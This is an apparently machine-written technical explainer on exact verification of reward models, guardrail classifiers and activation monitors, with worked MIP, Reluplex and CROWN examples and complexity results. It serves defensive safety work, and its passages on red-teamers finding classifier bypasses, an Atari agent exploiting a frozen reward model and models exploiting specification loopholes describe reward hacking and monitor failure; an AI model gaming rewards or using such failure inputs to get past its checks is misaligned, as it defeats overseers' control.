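# Exact search for worst-case inputs to reward models, guardrail classifiers and monitors

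## What is an exact search for worst-case inputs?

An exact search for worst-case inputs takes a trained neural network and a specified set of inputs, and either finds an input in the set that makes the network fail or proves mathematically that the set contains none. The field that studies these searches is called neural network verification. Its researchers have run a yearly competition between their programs since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

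AI developers rely on trained networks to judge what a language model reads and writes. A reward model scores a response, and that score becomes the training target for another model. A guardrail classifier reads a prompt or a response and decides whether to block it. It is called a refusal classifier if its output decides whether the system refuses a request. A monitor checks a model's text or internal workings and flags problems. Developers mostly test these networks by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the network and record which attacks succeed. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that this method establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible."

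### From text to a score

Reward models, guardrail classifiers and monitors all turn text into a number in much the same way. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function in verification work is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers also mix information between tokens. Engineers call the intermediate numbers activations.

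Most of the network is the backbone, a large language model that turns the whole text into one vector. The head is the small final layer that turns this vector into a score. If Φ(t) is the backbone's vector for a text t, a typical head computes w·Φ(t) + b, a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. Training fixes w, b and the parameters of Φ. The trained network is then a fully specified mathematical function, so it is possible to prove statements about it.

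In a reward model, the score is usually the raw output of the head. Developers train the model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard formula for the predicted probability that response 1 beats response 2, σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a fixed threshold on a reward means little by itself. It makes more sense to ask whether a given kind of bad answer can ever outscore a given good answer to the same prompt.

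Guardrail classifiers flag a text when its score exceeds a threshold. In the version that Kezins and colleagues analyse, the score of a text t is σ(w·Φ(t) + b) and the threshold is τ. Developers choose τ by balancing missed harm against false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic set the threshold for some of their classifiers so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

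*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier on the first model's activations. Probes add little computation because the first model has already produced the activations. The simplest probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries at each token, averages the sums over the tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Another version first passes each vector through a few ReLU layers. Google has deployed probes of this family in Gemini, its main language model.

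### Why rare errors matter

A reward model that is nearly always right can still be a bad training target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model produces answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% of the time and answer C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, and gives them scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary output the reward model seems accurate, since it ranks A above B and C seldom appears. But if a developer samples 35 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the sample will include C about half the time, and C will then be the answer kept.

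The same thing happens at scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured a widening gap between the score from the reward model used in training and the score from a larger "gold" model that stood in for the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) likewise describes true performance levelling off or falling once optimisation passes a certain budget. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal the company built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. Training spread these mentions to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had already started training the next model before it found the cause.

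Some errors in a reward model do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the result of training. The probability that the theorem allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so it does not guarantee in general that a wrong reward on an answer with 2% probability is harmless under heavy optimisation. But it does mean that the worst input over every string of characters may not matter, because it might be gibberish that no model would ever write and that training would therefore never reach.

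People deliberately look for inputs that get past guardrail classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers sent about 695,000 queries to an earlier Anthropic system and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, roughly one for every 53,000 queries. A replacement design had 2 in 226,000 queries. Failures this rare would hardly show up in a random sample of traffic, but an attacker does not sample at random and can reuse a method that works. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, and a developer would rather know the lowest score that the classifier gives to anything it should block.

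### The problem stated formally

Write f for the network, seen as a function from an input x to a score, and X for the region, the set of inputs over which the developer wants the worst case. The problem has an optimisation form and a decision form:

- Find the minimum (or maximum) of f(x) over all x in X.
- Decide whether any x in X has f(x) ≤ τ.

The second form suits a classifier that should score everything in X above τ. For a reward model, f can be the score of a good response minus the score of a bad one, with τ = 0. Knowing the minimum answers the decision question for every threshold. The minimum can also be approximated by answering the decision question repeatedly, each time setting τ to the midpoint of the interval known to contain the minimum. Each answer halves that interval, so ten answers shrink it about a thousandfold.

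A specification consists of a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. Ladner and colleagues explain that each problem instance in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and that the file encoding the specification describes a counterexample. The verdicts are therefore named for whether a counterexample exists, which confuses newcomers. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that the solver found an input in the region that breaks the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

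Trying every input is infeasible even when the region is finite, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. Exact methods avoid testing inputs one by one by analyzing the network's weights. They use mixed-integer programming (MIP), SMT solving, or branch and bound, which splits the region into cases and discards whole groups of them at a time.

### Three kinds of tool

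A toy network shows how the available tools differ. Suppose a guardrail classifier took a single number x between 0 and 1 instead of a text, and computed

s(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.70) + 200·ReLU(x − 0.71) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.72).

Every x stands for something harmful, so the score should stay above 0.5. It equals 1 except between 0.70 and 0.72, where it dips to 0 at x = 0.71. The score is at or below 0.5 on 1% of the region.

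A heuristic attack looks for a bad input by trying inputs at random or by following the slope of the score downhill. One hundred random tries miss this dip 37% of the time. Following the slope doesn't help, because the score is flat over 98% of the region. If the attack does hit the dip, anyone can confirm the low score by running that input through the network. If it misses, the developer learns only that those tries failed.

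Another kind of tool, the sound but incomplete verifier, computes safe bounds over a range of inputs instead of checking individual inputs. The crudest version finds the lowest and highest possible values of each ReLU separately and adds up the worst combination. For x between 0 and 0.6, all three ReLUs are zero, so the score is exactly 1 and the tool proves the property there. For x between 0.8 and 1, the true score is also exactly 1, but the crude bound is −39 because the tool lets each ReLU take its worst value independently, which no single x could produce. The property is true in this range, but the tool cannot prove it, an outcome that *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state.

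A complete verifier analyzes the network without that slack. The three ReLUs switch on at 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, so the score consists of four straight pieces, each lowest at one of its ends. Checking the five endpoints gives a minimum of 0 at x = 0.71, so the result for the full region is SAT. The same reasoning gives UNSAT for the range from 0.8 to 1.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) classes methods based on bound propagation, like the crude one above, as sound but notes that they need not be complete. Developers of SMT, MIP and branch-and-bound methods describe them as both sound and complete, but these methods can be slow. The toy network has three ReLUs and only four pieces, but n ReLUs can give up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The general problem is NP-hard, so no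 known method solves every case quickly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe that tool builders usually give up soundness, completeness, or an answer in reasonable time. Early exact tools gave up reasonable running time, while many later tools stayed sound but gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

| Verdict | Which tool can return it | What the developer now knows | What stays open |
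|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample (SAT) | Heuristic attack, complete verifier | This input breaks the property | How many others there are, and whether a worse one exists |
| Nothing found | Heuristic attack | These attempts failed | Whether a counterexample exists |
| Certificate (UNSAT) | Incomplete verifier, complete verifier | No input in the region breaks the property | Inputs outside the region, and failures that the property does not describe |
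| Unknown | Incomplete verifier | The bounds were too loose | Whether the property holds |
| Timeout | Complete verifier | The search needed more time | Whether the property holds |

A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that running the counterexample through the network confirms a SAT answer, while an UNSAT answer needs a separate proof that covers every case into which the solver split the problem.

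### Exact relative to what?

"Exact" describes the search, not how well the specification captures what the developer cares about. Meng and colleagues make this point for image classifiers, where the usual region contains every image within a small distance of a given one. If the distance is too small, the proof is weak evidence of real robustness, but if it is too large, the region includes images that really show something else, for which a changed answer is not an error.

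Regions are harder to define for text. Changing every pixel of a photograph by 1% doesn't change what it shows, but there is no equally natural small change to a sentence, and inserting "not" can reverse its meaning. Kezins and colleagues also argue that there is no natural way to specify which texts count as "harmful behavior". They instead define their regions in the backbone's vector space, around the vectors of known harmful prompts. This makes the mathematics easy, but a counterexample is then a vector, and there may be no text that produces it.

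Somebody also has to think of the property to check. Even a perfect solver would not have revealed OpenAI's goblin problem until an engineer wrote down that creature words should not raise the score.

The idea entered alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their users intend, in 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, proposed learning a reward model from user feedback and training agents against it. It named formal verification as one of five ways to gain trust in the result, alongside design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. Researchers had by then verified networks of over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought that verifying agents of practical size might soon be possible. They also wanted to check reward functions, for instance for incentives to interfere with an off-switch.

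Since nobody can write out human intentions as a formula, they suggested that a separately trained model could supply the specification. A proof would then be only as useful as the learned specification was accurate. They also warned that a model trained to be easier to verify may pass by exploiting loopholes in the specification, much as an agent exploits a reward model. They reproduced an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher scores from it while its actual game score collapsed. To address this, they suggested continually correcting the specification with user feedback during training. Each proof would then cover only the version of the specification that the solver checked.

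## How does a trained network become a problem a solver can answer?

General-purpose solvers take variables and constraints as input, so an exact search begins by translating the network into that form. Each number the network computes becomes a variable, and each step of the computation becomes one or more constraints on those variables. Any set of values that satisfies all the constraints then corresponds to one run of the network on one input. To look for a counterexample, the developer limits the input variables to the region and adds the failure as a condition on the output. If the solver finds values that fit, the input values among them are the counterexample. If it proves that no values fit, the property holds.

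A network with two neurons is enough to show the whole procedure. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

Suppose a high score s is the failure, as when a reward model overrates a bad answer. We can then ask whether s can exceed 2.5, or whether it can reach 1.9.

### The MIP encoding

The linear steps need no work, because a = x₁ + x₂ is already an equation. The ReLU is harder, since its graph has a kink that no single set of linear constraints can follow. The usual remedy is an extra variable z that must equal 0 or 1 and records whether the neuron is off or on. If h = max(a, 0), and a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are:

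- h ≥ a
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- h ≤ u·z

When z = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a, this gives h = a, and h ≥ 0 then restricts the case to inputs where a is not negative. The fourth constraint becomes h ≤ u, which always holds because a is never above u. When z = 0, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ a then restricts the case to inputs where a is not positive. The third constraint becomes h ≤ a − l, which always holds because a is never below l. The four constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Engineers call this a big-M encoding because l and u serve as the large constant M that switches a constraint off when it should not apply.

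In the example, a and b both range from −2 to 2. With h₁ for ReLU(a) and h₂ for ReLU(b), the full program is:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ ≥ a, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≤ a + 2(1 − z₁), h₁ ≤ 2z₁
- h₂ ≥ b, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ b + 2(1 − z₂), h₂ ≤ 2z₂
- s = h₁ + h₂
- z₁ and z₂ each equal 0 or 1

Once z₁ and z₂ have values, only linear constraints remain. Maximising s is then a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with many thousands of variables. There are four cases:

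| z₁, z₂ | Inputs in this case | Score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ | 2, for instance at (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a = x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0 | b = x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| 0, 0 | a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of s is 2, so the query "s > 2.5" is UNSAT. The query "s ≥ 1.9" is SAT, with a counterexample at (1, 1), where a = 2, b = 0 and s = 2.

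Real specifications are often more complicated than one threshold. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that any "and/or" combination of linear conditions on the outputs can be encoded in a few extra layers at the end of the network, so the solver only has to determine whether a single number can fall below zero. The sigmoid at the end of a guardrail classifier can be left out of the program because it always increases, which makes σ(r) ≤ τ equivalent to r ≤ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

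### Why the bounds matter

The bounds l and u have to be valid. If a developer wrongly set u to 0.5 for both neurons in the example, the constraints would exclude every input with a or b above 0.5. The solver would report a maximum of 1 and falsely certify that the score never reaches 1.9.

Valid but loose bounds slow the search without changing the answer. A MIP solver usually starts by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose maximum is too high. That first maximum is 3 with bounds of −2 and 2, but 101 with bounds of −100 and 100. In a large network, an estimate that poor forces the solver to examine far more cases before it can rule any out.

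Tight bounds can also remove cases. Suppose the region shrinks to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25. Both a and b then lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are on for every input in the region. We can set h₁ = a and h₂ = b without any z, and the problem becomes one linear program with s = 2x₁. If a neuron is off over the whole region, we can set its h to 0. Researchers call a neuron stable if it is always on or always off over the region, and only unstable neurons need a z.

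The standard early version of this encoding comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). Several groups had already written networks as mixed-integer programs, but most used the same constant M on both sides of zero instead of separate values for l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first computed bounds with interval arithmetic, which is fast but crude, then solved linear programs for better bounds only where a neuron's sign was still undecided. They tested the verifier on classifiers of handwritten digits, letting every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of these networks, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with about 4,600 seconds when it used the same M on both sides of zero.

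For that network, the solver found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others. A strong gradient attack had found counterexamples for 4.11%. On an image classifier with 107,496 units, the verifier hit the 20-minute time limit for only 0.31% of the images.

The number of unstable neurons helps explain those results. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. The first was trained with a method that keeps provable bounds tight. It averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took an average of 3.5 seconds to solve. The second was trained on adversarial examples, and it averaged 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds. A network ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs, had only 312 unstable ones and took 46 seconds, so a network's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. But the regions were also tiny, each a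 small neighbourhood of a single image, and a wider region leaves more neurons unstable.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, searched the widest possible region, every image the network could receive. They asked how confident a classifier must be before a given change, such as blacking out a small square, can never alter its answer. Their verifier, VHAGaR, still uses a MIP encoding, but it adds constraints for neurons whose states depend on one another and first runs an attack to give the solver a good starting solution. These additions made it about 79 times faster than the plain encoding. The search did not always finish within the three-hour limit, but a MIP solver that stops early still returns lower and upper bounds on the answer.

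### The SMT route

An SMT solver can express a ReLU directly as a choice: either a ≥ 0 and h = a, or a ≤ 0 and h = 0. A general-purpose solver that tries both options for every neuron soon has too many cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that delays the choice for as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a tentative value for every variable. When a variable lies outside its limits, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is within its limits or it can show that no solution exists. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs this like any other violation, by changing one of the two values.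 It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same ReLU needs too many repairs. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five.

One run the rules allow for the query "s ≥ 1.9" starts with all variables at 0. The score s is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 1.9, then raises h₁ to 1.9 to restore the equation s = h₁ + h₂. Now h₁ no longer matches a, which is still 0, so the algorithm raises a to 1.9. To satisfy a = x₁ + x₂ with neither input above 1, it sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. That makes b equal to 0.1 while h₂ is still 0, so the algorithm raises h₂ to 0.1, which raises s to 2. Every constraint now holds, and the algorithm has found the counterexample (1, 0.9) without splitting.

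The query "s > 2.5" needs splits, because no repair can succeed. If a is off, h₁ = 0 and s = h₂, which is at most 2, so the algorithm can close this case without splitting on b. If a is on, it has to split on b as well. The score is then a with b off and 2x₁ with b on, and neither can exceed 2. The algorithm therefore closes three cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of neurons, closing a case early can eliminate an enormous number of patterns.

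Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. One property was that when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict", where lower means better, stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks and timed out on four. The proofs took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough. For another property, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network's output disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

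Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a default procedure that adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being consistent and tries to reduce this total to zero, at which point it has a counterexample. The previous procedure repaired ReLUs one at a time. If the total stops falling, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to affect it most. After each split, it recomputes the bounds on every neuron, which can settle other neurons without splitting on them. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition.

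Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed another technique, conflict-driven clause learning, from SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. Their tool, NeuralSAT, uses a true-or-false variable to record whether each neuron is on or off. When a combination of choices rules out a counterexample, the tool identifies which choices were responsible and adds a rule against repeating them. Suppose no counterexample can have neuron 3 off and neuron 7 on. NeuralSAT then records "3 is on or 7 is off". Whenever a later branch turns neuron 3 off, the rule turns neuron 7 off too, and the tool skips the half of that branch where neuron 7 is on. NeuralSAT can also abandon a search that is going badly and restart with a different order of splits, keeping the rules it has learned.

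Duong and colleagues chose 60 difficult problems, of which NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned rules, so the experiment measures the benefit of restarting with those rules, not of learning them. Across five sets of benchmarks, NeuralSAT solved 547 problems, compared with 239 for the 2021 version of Marabou and 585 for α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. Marabou did better than NeuralSAT on the smallest networks but could not run on the larger ones.

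Reluplex used only limited conflict analysis. It could undo several splits at once if an early one had caused the contradiction. *PICID* (2025) brings full clause learning to Marabou. Whenever Marabou proves that a case contains no counterexample, *PICID* analyses the proof to find a small set of splits that is enough to make the case impossible, and turns that set into a rule.

### One tree, two ways to search it

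Setting z₁ to 0 in the MIP encoding is the same as choosing "a is off" in Reluplex. A MIP solver that branches on z₁ first would answer the 2.5 question with the same three cases. Bunel and colleagues show more generally that Reluplex and Planet, another early SMT-based verifier, are both forms of branch and bound, the method that MIP solvers use. Each explores a tree in which every fork fixes a neuron as on or off, and discards a branch when a simplified version of the problem shows that it holds no counterexample. The tools differ in which neuron they split next, how tight their simplified problem is, and what information they keep from failed branches.

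Neither SMT nor MIP solvers have been consistently faster in comparisons. Katz and colleagues ran eight queries about the drone networks on Reluplex, an SMT solver, and on Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi solved three within a second each and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. But on digit classifiers, the MIP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, which has tighter bounds, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Marabou now includes an optional mode that uses Gurobi to solve the whole problem because, as Wu and colleagues explain, each approach does well on problems where the other struggles. The quality of the bounds seems to matter more than whether a tool is a MIP or an SMT solver.

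### How hard the problem can get

The problem is hard in the worst case under any encoding, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

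The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, build a network with a single hidden layer for any such puzzle. Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Two kinds of term make up the score:

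- For each letter, the network adds ReLU(½ − p) + ReLU(p − ½). This equals ½ if p is exactly 0 or 1 and is smaller for anything in between.
- For each clause, the network subtracts a penalty. For "P or Q or not R" the penalty is ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

With n letters, the score can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, that is, only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly decide whether any network's score reaches a threshold could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

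Katz and colleagues had published a similar argument along with Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange found a gap in it. The component that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted ½. They repaired this and supplied a missing step in the proof that the problem is no harder than NP. They argue that guessing the on-off pattern of the neurons leaves only a linear program to solve. The problem is therefore easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' experience that running time depends mostly on the unstable neurons.

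A simpler specification does not help either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that certifying even a one-layer network with one output is hard, for any fixed threshold and any region with nonzero volume. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof behind an UNSAT answer from Marabou can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

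Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, up to a point, because a verifier can go through all the pieces on which the network is linear, as with the one-input toy classifier earlier. For one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs d, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to nᵈ as the number of neurons n increases. With 100 neurons there can be 5,051 pieces for two inputs and about 7 × 10²⁰ for twenty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case no method does essentially better than this enumeration, assuming a standard conjecture about how long 3-SAT takes to solve. The inputs to a language model's layers are vectors with thousands of entries, which makes enumeration infeasible.

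All these theorems concern the worst network anyone could construct. They rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, which is why every complete tool needs a time limit. They do not imply that a given guardrail classifier or reward model is hard to check. The drone networks had far too many patterns to enumerate, yet Reluplex proved most of the properties that held.

Small random changes to a network's weights, of the kind training introduces, do not in general make exact verification easy. Soltanalian (2026) proves this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, which means that hard cases need not depend on perfectly chosen weights. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on some contrived problems but fast once small random errors are added to their numbers. Soltanalian's proof encodes 3-SAT puzzles with four ReLUs per clause, so that solvable puzzles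 and puzzles far from solvable produce clearly different maximum scores. With random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight, the two kinds can almost always still be told apart by those scores. To check the construction, Soltanalian also wrote 18 small puzzles as big-M programs with up to 188 ReLUs, and the solver's maxima matched the formula to within rounding error. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

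## How do bounds and branching replace checking every case?

A person can check all four on-off patterns of the two-neuron network, but the drone networks had far too many to check one by one. Verifiers instead compute a bound that holds for a whole set of inputs. If the bound is tight enough, it settles every pattern in the set. Otherwise, the verifier splits the set into smaller ones and bounds each of those.

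The running example is again s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that s never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. If a layer computes y = Wx + c, and each input lies between l and u, the limits on the output are:

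- lower limit: W⁺l + W⁻u + c
- upper limit: W⁺u + W⁻l + c

W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the same matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The formula multiplies each weight by whichever end of its input's range gives the smallest result for the lower limit and the largest for the upper limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, a and b each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and s is at most 4. Reaching 4 would require x₂ = 1 for the first neuron and x₂ = −1 for the second. The intervals don't rule this out because they only record each neuron's range, not that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

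This error compounds with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) had to use intervals for some hidden neurons to spread a verifier over two GPUs. The final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in one four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one, compared with the tighter linear bounds described below.

Interval bounds can still work on a network trained for them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, included the interval bound in the training objective, and training adapted the networks until the bound became tight. Only developers willing to change how the classifier is trained can use this method.

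### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If a neuron's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any slope α from 0 to 1:

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope. A slope of 0 matches the flat half of the ReLU exactly, and a slope of 1 matches the rising half. Stable neurons need no approximation because their graph over the region is a straight line.

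The best-known version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. Here that is s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative. Both weights here are 1, and with l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is a/2 + 1. This gives s ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1).
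3. Replace a and b with their formulas from the layer before. The result is s ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. In a deeper network, repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left.
5. Set each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest. With x₁ = 1, s is at most 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels in step 3. It accounts for shared inputs because it stays a formula until the last step.

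Step 2 requires l and u for every neuron. CROWN computes them layer by layer, starting with the earliest, by running the same backward pass with each hidden neuron treated as the output. The computation is almost entirely matrix multiplication, and Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They also used tangents and chords as the bounding lines for smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

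### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN sets the lower slope to 1 if u is at least |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. To bound s from below, for example, CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives s ≥ a + b = 2x₁, and 2x₁ can be as low as −2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives s ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum of s.

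α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by rule. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that a set of slopes α produces, the method looks for

max over α of [ min over x in the region of L(x, α) ]

The inner minimum is the easy calculation in step 5. α-CROWN searches for the outer maximum by adjusting the slopes with gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

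Lower slopes can also affect upper bounds. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that the backward pass uses a neuron's lower line in an upper bound whenever the neuron's coefficient is negative. In the bound s ≤ 3, both coefficients are positive, so no choice of lower slopes can improve it.

The linear program that a MIP solver starts from also gave a maximum of 3. Xu and colleagues explain that the two methods agree because, for fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can also tighten l and u during the search, so it sometimes gives a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps them fixed.

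### Branch and bound

A bound of 3 is too loose to prove that s never exceeds 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem. Bunel and colleagues give the method in a general form, which for this kind of query works as follows:

1. Start a list containing one case, the full region.
2. Take a case off the list and compute an upper bound on the score there.
3. If the bound is within the threshold, discard the case.
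4. Otherwise, try some actual inputs from the case. If one breaks the property, stop and report SAT.
5. If none does, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.
6. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, report UNSAT.

In the example, the verifier computes five bounds:

| Case | Bound on s | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Full region | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | b/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Discard |
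| a ≥ 0 | a + b/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a ≤ 2 | Discard |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Discard |

The splits are the same as in the Reluplex example. With a off, b's upper line is accurate enough to settle the case. With a on, the error in that line still allows a score of 3 at the input (1, 1), so the verifier has to split on b as well. The list is then empty, so the property holds.

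The same tree also gives the exact maximum, which is 2, because every discarded case has a bound of 2 and the input (1, 1) scores 2. To find a maximum, the verifier keeps the best score found so far from an actual input and discards any case whose bound is no higher. If time runs out, no input can score higher than the largest bound among the unfinished and discarded cases.

### Making the bounds respect a split

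Splitting on a neuron adds a constraint such as a ≥ 0, but plain CROWN cannot use it. In the case where a is on, s = a + ReLU(b), which is at least a + αb. Over the full square of inputs, the minimum of a + αb is −2 whatever α is, because the square includes inputs where a is negative. The lower bound on s was 0 before the split, so splitting has made it worse.

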